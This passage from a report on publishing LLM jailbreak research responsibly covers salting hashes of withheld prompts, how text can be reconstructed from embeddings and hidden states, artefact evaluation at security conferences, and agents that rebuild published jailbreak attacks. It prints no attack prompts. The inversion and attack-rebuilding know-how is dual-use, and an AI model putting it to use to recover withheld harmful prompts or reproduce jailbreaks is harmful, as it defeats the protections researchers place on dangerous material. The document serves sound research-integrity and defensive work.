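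If a release includes hashes of model replies, anyone can also guess the short ones. They can hash a few standard refusals and find out which prompts received them. Normalising the text before hashing makes guessing easier, because the guess no longer has to match the original's capitals and spaces.

Guessing does no harm when the prompt comes from a public dataset. For prompts that the authors wrote and decided to withhold, they can add a salt before hashing. The protection depends on who knows the salt:

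| Method | Can strangers test guesses? | Who can confirm a prompt? | Which exact duplicates are visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No salt | Yes | Anyone with the text | Within the release and across releases |
| Published salt | Yes, but they must hash their guesses again for this release | Anyone with the text | Within the release |
| One secret salt | No | People with the text and the salt | Within the release |
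| A secret salt for each prompt | No | People with the text and that prompt's salt | None |

Keeping the salt secret stops outsiders from confirming that they have fetched the right prompt and from finding copies shared by two datasets. In the collection of malicious skills described earlier, 852 surplus copies had identical content hashes. If each source had used its own secret salt, comparing the published hashes would not have revealed copies shared between sources.

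A separate salt for each prompt is the best choice for most withheld prompts. The authors can then give a reviewer one prompt and its salt to check against the published hash, without letting the reviewer test guesses for any other prompt. Each salt should be long and random, such as 128 bits, because a short one can be guessed along with the prompt. The authors must also keep the salts, because without them they can't prove which text belongs to which hash. They should salt the hash of the normalised text too, since an unsalted hash would let anyone test guesses for that prompt.

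### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts have similar lists. Publishing embeddings in place of prompts can still reveal much of the text, although other researchers could use them to find near-duplicates or train simple detectors without reading any prompts.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct text from its embedding. The model embeds each attempt, compares the result with the original embedding and revises the attempt. The results below come from the most thorough search they report for each kind of text. The word score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the recovered tokens match the originals, regardless of order.

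| Texts | Embedding model | Average length in tokens | Recovered exactly | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GTR-base | 32 | 92.0% | 99 |
| Web passages | OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 32 | 60.9% | 96 |
| Longer web passages | OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 81 | 8.0% | 84 |
| Clinical notes | GTR-base | 32 | 26.0% | 81 |

Exact recovery drops sharply for longer texts, but the model still recovers most of the words. It recovered 89% of the full names in the clinical notes, although it had not trained on such notes. An author who wants to hide a dangerous detail should therefore give the word score as much weight as exact recovery.

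Text can also be recovered from newer commercial embeddings. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted the same method to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitals and spaces. These instructions are closer in form to harmful requests than Wikipedia passages are, but neither study used jailbreak prompts, so the recovery rate for those is unknown.

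To use this method, an attacker has to know the embedding model and be able to query it. A careful release names the model and its version, which helps reproducibility but also tells an attacker which model to query. Choosing an obscure model offers little protection, because the method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) recovers the main meaning of a text without special training for each embedding model.

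Adding random noise to embeddings may help. Morris and colleagues report that a small amount cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original level, while search results got only 2% worse. The paper's text links this effect to a noise level of 0.01 and a much milder effect to 0.1, which is probably a misprint because more noise should do more damage. They call the experiment a basic check, and it covers only simple attacks. Authors who rely on noise should test it on their own data. Better reconstruction methods may also appear after publication; *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) recounts that early work recovered only an unordered collection of words.

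### Hidden states and scores

Some detectors use a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token as it processes a prompt. Publishing these states would let others train and compare detectors without the prompt text, but it may also let them reconstruct the prompts.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states. Let r(s; θ) be the state at the last token of prompt s in a model with weights θ. For two different prompts s and s′, consider

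h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

h is zero only if the two states are identical. The calculations in a standard LLM are so smooth that h must be zero either for all weights or only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing on it. The proof rules out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. It then shows that ordinary training doesn't move the weights into the thin set. Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models.

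How easily someone can recover the prompt depends on which hidden states are public. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the states for all positions match only one prompt, so the difficulty is finding it efficiently. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that position, so someone who has the model can identify the tokens one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 100 tokens, this takes at most 5 million trials, compared with 50,000^100 possible prompts. Releasing the states for every position is therefore little safer than releasing the text.

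The prompt can in principle be recovered from the last state alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient method. Anyone with the model can still test a complete guess at the prompt, much as they can with an unsalted hash. The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that quantisation can make two prompts produce the same state.

The full list of probabilities for a model's next token carries a similar risk. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to these lists, with the same caveat about rounding, and cites earlier work that used a learned method to recover prompts from such lists in practice.

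A single detector score reveals much less. Scores rounded to two decimal places can take only 101 values, so many of the 8,000 prompts must share a score. A score with many decimal places can help someone confirm a guess at the prompt, because the same prompt always gets nearly the same score. However, rounding can make a score appear to cross the detector's threshold. If the detector blocks prompts that score at least 0.62, a score of 0.617 rounds to 0.62 and looks as if it should have been blocked. The `flagged` column preserves the original decision. Rounding can also create ties, which slightly change the AUC, so authors should also calculate the published AUC from the rounded scores and report any difference.

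Some files contain more detail than a score but less than a full set of hidden states, and nobody seems to have measured the risk of releasing them. Luo and colleagues stored 3,072 attention values for each of 400 prompts and could recompute every detector score exactly from them. Releasing these values would let outsiders check an extra step of the analysis. But the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues concerns hidden states, not attention values, and none of the studies cited here tested whether attention values reveal the prompts. Until someone tests this, researchers should share them only with people who could also see the prompts.

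Authors often don't need to publish embeddings. The group numbers in the split assignment are enough to show which prompts are near-duplicates, and nobody can reconstruct a prompt from its group number.

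## What artefact evaluation checks and what it misses

Readers of a sanitised release can't see the withheld text, but a conference can ask someone to examine it in confidence. In artefact evaluation, which is separate from the review of the paper, volunteers check whether the artefacts are available, whether they work and whether they yield the paper's results. All four leading security conferences now offer it: USENIX Security, NDSS (the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium), ACM CCS (the Conference on Computer and Communications Security) and IEEE S&P (the Symposium on Security and Privacy). *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that USENIX Security set up its committee in 2020 and CCS in 2023, when NDSS and IEEE S&P still had none.

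### Rules and badges in 2026

USENIX has the strictest rules. For the 2026 symposium, authors had to list their artefacts in an "Open Science" appendix and make them available when they submitted the paper. After acceptance, the evaluation committee checked that everything on the list was in a permanent public archive such as Zenodo, and a GitHub repository did not count. Papers that failed the check lost their acceptance.

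ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* requires a similar appendix, and reviewers may reject a paper if they can't judge its central contribution without a missing artefact. IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to submit artefacts, and NDSS makes submission optional.

| Conference | Must authors release artefacts? | Evaluation | Material too sensitive to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Yes, unless reviewers accept a reason for withholding them | Availability check compulsory, other checks optional | Authors can restrict access to it and still apply for the other badges |
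| ACM CCS | They must list them and justify any they withhold | Optional | Authors can supply partial, synthetic or redacted substitutes |
| IEEE S&P | No | Optional | Authors can delay its release, but the committee won't evaluate proprietary artefacts that will never be public |
| NDSS | No | Optional | No exception in the call for artefacts |

USENIX Security and IEEE S&P award three badges. For "Artifacts Available", evaluators only confirm that the right files are in a permanent archive. For "Artifacts Functional", they check that the artefact does what the paper describes. IEEE S&P also requires it to work on machines other than the authors'. For "Results Reproduced", they use the artefact to reproduce the paper's main results. IEEE S&P requires these to match only within a tolerance. At both conferences, at least two people review each artefact.

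Evaluators work from an artefact appendix. USENIX's *Submission instructions* recommend an appendix of at most three pages that describes the hardware and software, lists the paper's main claims and explains how to reproduce each one. Authors write the list of claims, so evaluators may never have tested a claim that appears only in the paper's abstract. Readers can find such claims by comparing the abstract with the list.

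The NDSS *Results* for 2025 show that 45 artefacts earned the top badge, "reproduced", or 90% of those whose authors applied for it. NDSS evaluated 63 artefacts that year and 114 in 2026. The *Results* for 2026 list 112 as available, 97 as functional and 70 as reproduced. The IEEE S&P *Results* for 2026 list 56, 46 and 37 in the same categories. The lower counts for the higher badges don't show how many artefacts failed, because authors choose which badges to apply for.

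### Harmful material under review

In its call for papers for 2026, USENIX accepted several reasons for withholding artefacts. One was to stop people from using an attack before defences against it are in place. That reason suits wrappers for hosted models better than wrappers for downloadable models, because downloadable models may never get a defence. For 2027, USENIX gives "adversarial risk" as an example of a reason, with no time limit.

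Authors with an accepted reason to withhold prompts still have to publish their code and any other harmless files, and USENIX can withdraw a paper's acceptance if they later restrict access to those files. The invented study in the previous sections would pass easily if its authors put the seven text-free files in a public archive and the prompts in a restricted one.

Evaluators at USENIX must treat artefacts as confidential and keep no part of them afterwards. For 2027, the organisers ask authors to show reviewers even the artefacts that will never be public, if possible. A "Results Reproduced" badge can therefore show that independent people obtained the main results using the original prompts, which readers could not learn from a sanitised release. Villa and colleagues made this possible by giving evaluators a key to their encrypted prompts.

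The other conferences offer less for this kind of study. IEEE S&P does not evaluate artefacts that will never be public. Its rule mentions proprietary material, so authors who plan to withhold jailbreak prompts permanently should ask whether it applies to them. ACM CCS encourages redacted substitutes, which let reviewers follow the method, but nobody can rerun an attack with them.

### When evaluators lack the hardware

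Many evaluators don't have a large GPU. At USENIX, authors can give them remote access to a suitable machine, and IEEE S&P asks authors to package artefacts so that they run on public research infrastructure. Remote access saves the evaluators money but makes the evaluation easier to pass. A library that the authors forgot to list may already be installed on the machine they provide, so the evaluators won't notice that the instructions omit it.

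IEEE S&P accepts scaled-down versions of long experiments if authors explain convincingly why the smaller result is meaningful. Evertz and colleagues provide scaled-down runs for people without GPUs, which show that the code works but don't reproduce the paper's numbers.

A small run may provide little evidence about a paper's result. In the secret-key game, two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots had attack success rates of 4.63% and 16.11%. Even if those rates were exactly right, an evaluator who made only 20 attempts on each snapshot instead of 1,000 would find no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction, about one time in six. Such a finding would be no reason to doubt the paper, and the expected result would be only weak evidence for it.

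The artefact appendices for two detectors show how much the requirements vary. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) detects jailbreak prompts from a model's hidden states, then alters those states to prevent a harmful reply. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) trains small classifiers on each layer's hidden states and combines several into one detector.

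| | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | At least two with 24 GB each; four RTX 4090s or one 80 GB A100 recommended | One 40 GB A100 recommended |
| Models that evaluators test | Five | One, Qwen3-4B, which stands for the rest |
| Stated computing time | About 7 hours | Just under 3 hours |
| Option without a GPU | None described | Looking up stored results |

Zhang and colleagues give times in "compute-hours" without saying which set-up the times refer to, so the total could be 7 GPU-hours or 28. The appendix does include all the prompts, among them jailbreak prompts from nine attack methods, and gives an expected result for each claim, such as an average detection accuracy of 0.95. The researchers warn that results may vary with the machine and with the random choice of calibration prompts, but they don't give a range, so an evaluator who gets 0.91 has to decide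 whether that is close enough.

Liu and colleagues make evaluation less demanding by using a single small model. An evaluator can confirm the detector's accuracy on Qwen3-4B, about 0.93 on one of the test sets, but not on the larger models in the paper. Even if every listed experiment succeeded, part of the claim that changes in the hidden states correlate with successful attacks would remain unconfirmed. The experiment listed for that claim charts how often the classifiers flag altered prompts but, as described, doesn't measure whether those prompts succeeded.

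The option without a GPU takes less than a minute because it only displays stored results. USENIX's advice to authors, *Tips*, warns that "merely producing the right output is not enough" and says they must document their scripts so others can see how the scripts support the claim. The other four experiments in the appendix do run the model, so evaluators don't have to rely on the stored results.

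The same advice is that authors should state the exact environment, the command for each claim and the approximate resources it takes, such as "5 minutes, 1 GB of disk space". It lists tools for measuring processor, memory, disk and network use, but none for GPUs. Authors can follow this advice without reporting how many GPU-hours the original study took.

### What happened when other researchers tried

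The largest study of security artefacts covers papers published before most LLM research. Olszewski and colleagues collected 744 papers that involved training a machine learning model and appeared at the four conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found no code for 60% of the papers, even after searching the web and the authors' sites. They tried to run the artefacts they found, spending up to an hour setting up each one and fixing problems. The project took about eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing.

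More than half (56%) of the artefacts that Olszewski and colleagues tested did not run. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) reused their data and reports that 46% of the repositories ran, slightly more than the 44% implied by the original figure, and that only 20% gave the same results as the paper. The 20% may understate reproducibility, because Olszewski and colleagues trained models for ten hours and ignored the recommended training times, some of which ran to months.

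Olszewski and colleagues also tested whether evaluation committees had made code more available. They found no statistically significant difference in availability between papers from before and after 2020. This is only weak evidence that committees have no effect, since only USENIX Security had one in the years they studied, and taking part was optional. Artefacts that had passed evaluation ran more often than the others. Evaluators may have helped authors fix problems, but authors with working code were probably also more willing to submit it.

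Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson, three researchers at the University of Southern California (USC), asked a harder question in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (2026). They took 97 artefacts that already had one of their conference's highest badges and tried to use them as a stranger would, without contacting the authors. The artefacts came from 2020 and a more recent year of two other security conferences, PETS and ACSAC. Ballon, in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, reports how many passed each stage:

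| Stage | Artefacts left | Share of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a top badge | 97 | 100% |
| The team could find them, with all essential parts | 85 | 88% |
| Suited a widely available computing environment | 62 | 64% |
| Ran within an hour | 43 | 44% |
| Took less than ten minutes of active work | 23 | 24% |

Of the 54 artefacts (56%) that did not reach the fourth stage, 23 needed special hardware or software that the team had decided not to use, so the 54 cannot all be counted as broken. Among the 62 that the team could reasonably try, 43 ran (69%). The one-hour limit was also strict, although the team could search online and ask AI tools for help.

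For LLM studies, the drop from 85 to 62 may matter most. A detector that needs an 80 GB GPU could fail to reach the next stage even if its code and instructions are flawless. The sample covers security research in general, so we can't take a rate for LLM artefacts from it.

### What a badge was meant to certify

Organisers can fairly reply that they never promised what the USC team tested. A badge means that evaluators could use an artefact around the time of publication. USENIX gives evaluators and authors about four weeks to discuss and fix problems, whereas the USC team had an hour and nobody to ask. Ballon adds that three artefacts that had worked during evaluation were unusable four months later. Evaluators could not have prevented that, because an artefact's dependencies can change after the review.

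A badge doesn't certify that a claim is true either. Olszewski and colleagues point out that faulty code that led to a wrong claim will lead to the same wrong claim when someone else runs it. For example, evaluators who reran Luo and colleagues' unreliable substitute judge on the same replies would have got much the same inflated attack success rates, and could have awarded the badge without breaking the rules.

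This defence is sound, but it leaves gaps that readers have to check themselves. An evaluator runs the code on a current machine, so a successful run doesn't show that the authors recorded the GPU and drivers they originally used. The badge also stays on the paper if a provider withdraws a hosted model and nobody can repeat the test. A paper with a badge therefore still needs the logs and stored outputs described earlier.

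### Can software do the checking?

NDSS evaluated nearly twice as many artefacts in 2026 as in 2025, and several groups have tried to automate part of this work. Heye and colleagues built a three-stage tool, whose first stage estimates how reproducible the work appears from a paper and its instructions. It gives an LLM the same sample texts under two prompts, one about papers that are easy to reproduce and one about papers that are hard to reproduce. The difference between the model's hidden states under the two prompts gives a direction, and a new paper's score depends on how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

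In the second stage, an LLM agent downloads the code, installs its dependencies, reads any error messages and tries again. It prepared a working environment for 28% of the artefacts that people had managed to run. For the others, evaluators get a log of what went wrong, which may save them time.

With its stages combined, the tool correctly classified the reproducibility of more than 72% of papers. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers in the test were reproducible. For instance, fewer than one in five of the 744 papers that Olszewski and colleagues studied came with code that ran, so a program that declared every paper impossible to run would be right about 82% of the time on that full set. Because the tool's score is based on a paper's wording, authors could also learn to raise it without improving their code.

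The third stage checks for flaws in a study's design, such as unrepresentative data, that evaluators can miss when they only rerun code. Heye and colleagues report an F1 score above 92% for detecting seven common flaws. Their labelled data came from only 30 papers, so the result needs testing on more.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of reproducing one chosen result from each of 100 machine learning papers from NeurIPS 2025. The researchers fixed in advance how closely an agent had to match each result and how many GPU-hours it could use, up to 96 on an H100. A separate LLM then traced the number the agent reported back to the run that produced it. An agent that copied the number from the paper scored zero.

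| What the authors had released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 33 | 27% |
| No code, so the agent had to write it | 33 | 15% |

Across the four agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded. More computing time would probably not have helped much, because failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Human evaluators would also do better to check intermediate results than to wait for the final one.

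An agent can fail even when a paper's result is correct and its release complete, as the 41% in the first row suggests, so these success rates are not judgements of the papers. Three of the four agents used open-weight models, and stronger models may do better. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have nearly mastered an older test, in which agents rerun code that people have already shown to work. Automation therefore seems closest for artefacts that authors have already cleaned up.

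None of this carries over directly to LLM security, because the benchmark excludes papers that depend on paid hosted models, which many jailbreak studies test. It does provide evidence about missing compute records. The team could take only 20 of the 100 computing estimates straight from the papers and had to work out the other 80, even though the NeurIPS checklist includes a question about computing resources.

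Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, automated the rebuilding of published jailbreak tests. Their agents rebuilt 30 attacks, taking about 28 minutes each on average. They had the original code to help with 22 of these and worked from the paper's text alone for the other 8. Where possible, they then used each original paper's model, settings and judge.

The success rates of the rebuilt attacks differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points in either direction, with individual results ranging from 16 points below to 20 points above. The rebuilt rates were only 0.26 points higher on average because the high and low results largely cancelled out.

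The method also favoured higher rates. If an attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, another agent looked for the cause and revised the code, and the team kept the revision if its success rate was at least as high. No agent rechecked attacks that came out too high, although a result 20 points above the published rate is as far off as one 20 points below. Fang and colleagues sensibly describe the gaps as estimates, because some papers omit settings and hosted models can vary between runs. Most of the rebuilt attacks came close to their published rates, which is encouraging for anyone checking published results but less so for authors who hope to prevent misuse by withholding code while describing the method in full.

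### Who pays and who benefits

Volunteers do most of the evaluating. NDSS's *Call for AEC Members* describes a committee made up mainly of experienced graduate students and postdocs, who each review five artefacts a year and spend 10 to 15 hours on each one. If each of the 114 artefacts in 2026 had two reviewers, the whole review took 2,280 to 3,420 hours. Evaluators with so little time per artefact can't be expected to repeat a project that took months of computing.

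Authors do the logging and cleaning, often at short notice. In the autumn cycle for NDSS 2026, they had nine days between the decision on their paper and the artefact deadline. USENIX gave authors in its second cycle a week to put their files in a permanent archive and five weeks to prepare for the other two badges. Nine days may be enough to tidy code and write instructions, but not to rerun months of experiments if nobody recorded the model's commit hash.

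Authors who take part get badges, and the best artefacts at three of the four conferences can win an award. Taking part may also bring authors more readers. Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks with runnable code had more citations, though the authors' reputations may explain some of the difference. Good records also help researchers correct their own work. Luo and colleagues could repair their mismatched results because they had stored enough detail to trace the error.

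USENIX has changed these incentives most by making artefact availability a condition of acceptance, so authors can no longer save time by releasing nothing. But the compulsory check compares the release with what they promised and the paper's main contributions, so a paper can probably pass without a hardware log or GPU-hour count. Checks that involve running the code remain optional.

One rule at ACM CCS may discourage careful checking. In the second cycle of 2026, authors had three extra days to upload artefacts after submitting the paper, but they could not change the paper and had to withdraw it if they found a discrepancy between the two. The rule stops authors from quietly rewriting their results, but it also gives a team that cleans its artefacts during those three days a reason not to look closely for errors.

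After publication, nobody has a duty to keep an artefact working. Mirkovic and Balenson propose "living artifacts", in which the published version stays unchanged while other researchers maintain newer versions and get credit for it. This could work for popular tools, as it does for open-source software, but an artefact that only one later team needs may never attract a maintainer.

For its 2026 symposium, USENIX invited papers that replicate earlier studies or investigate why a replication failed. For 2027, it no longer accepts replication papers, though it still requires artefacts.
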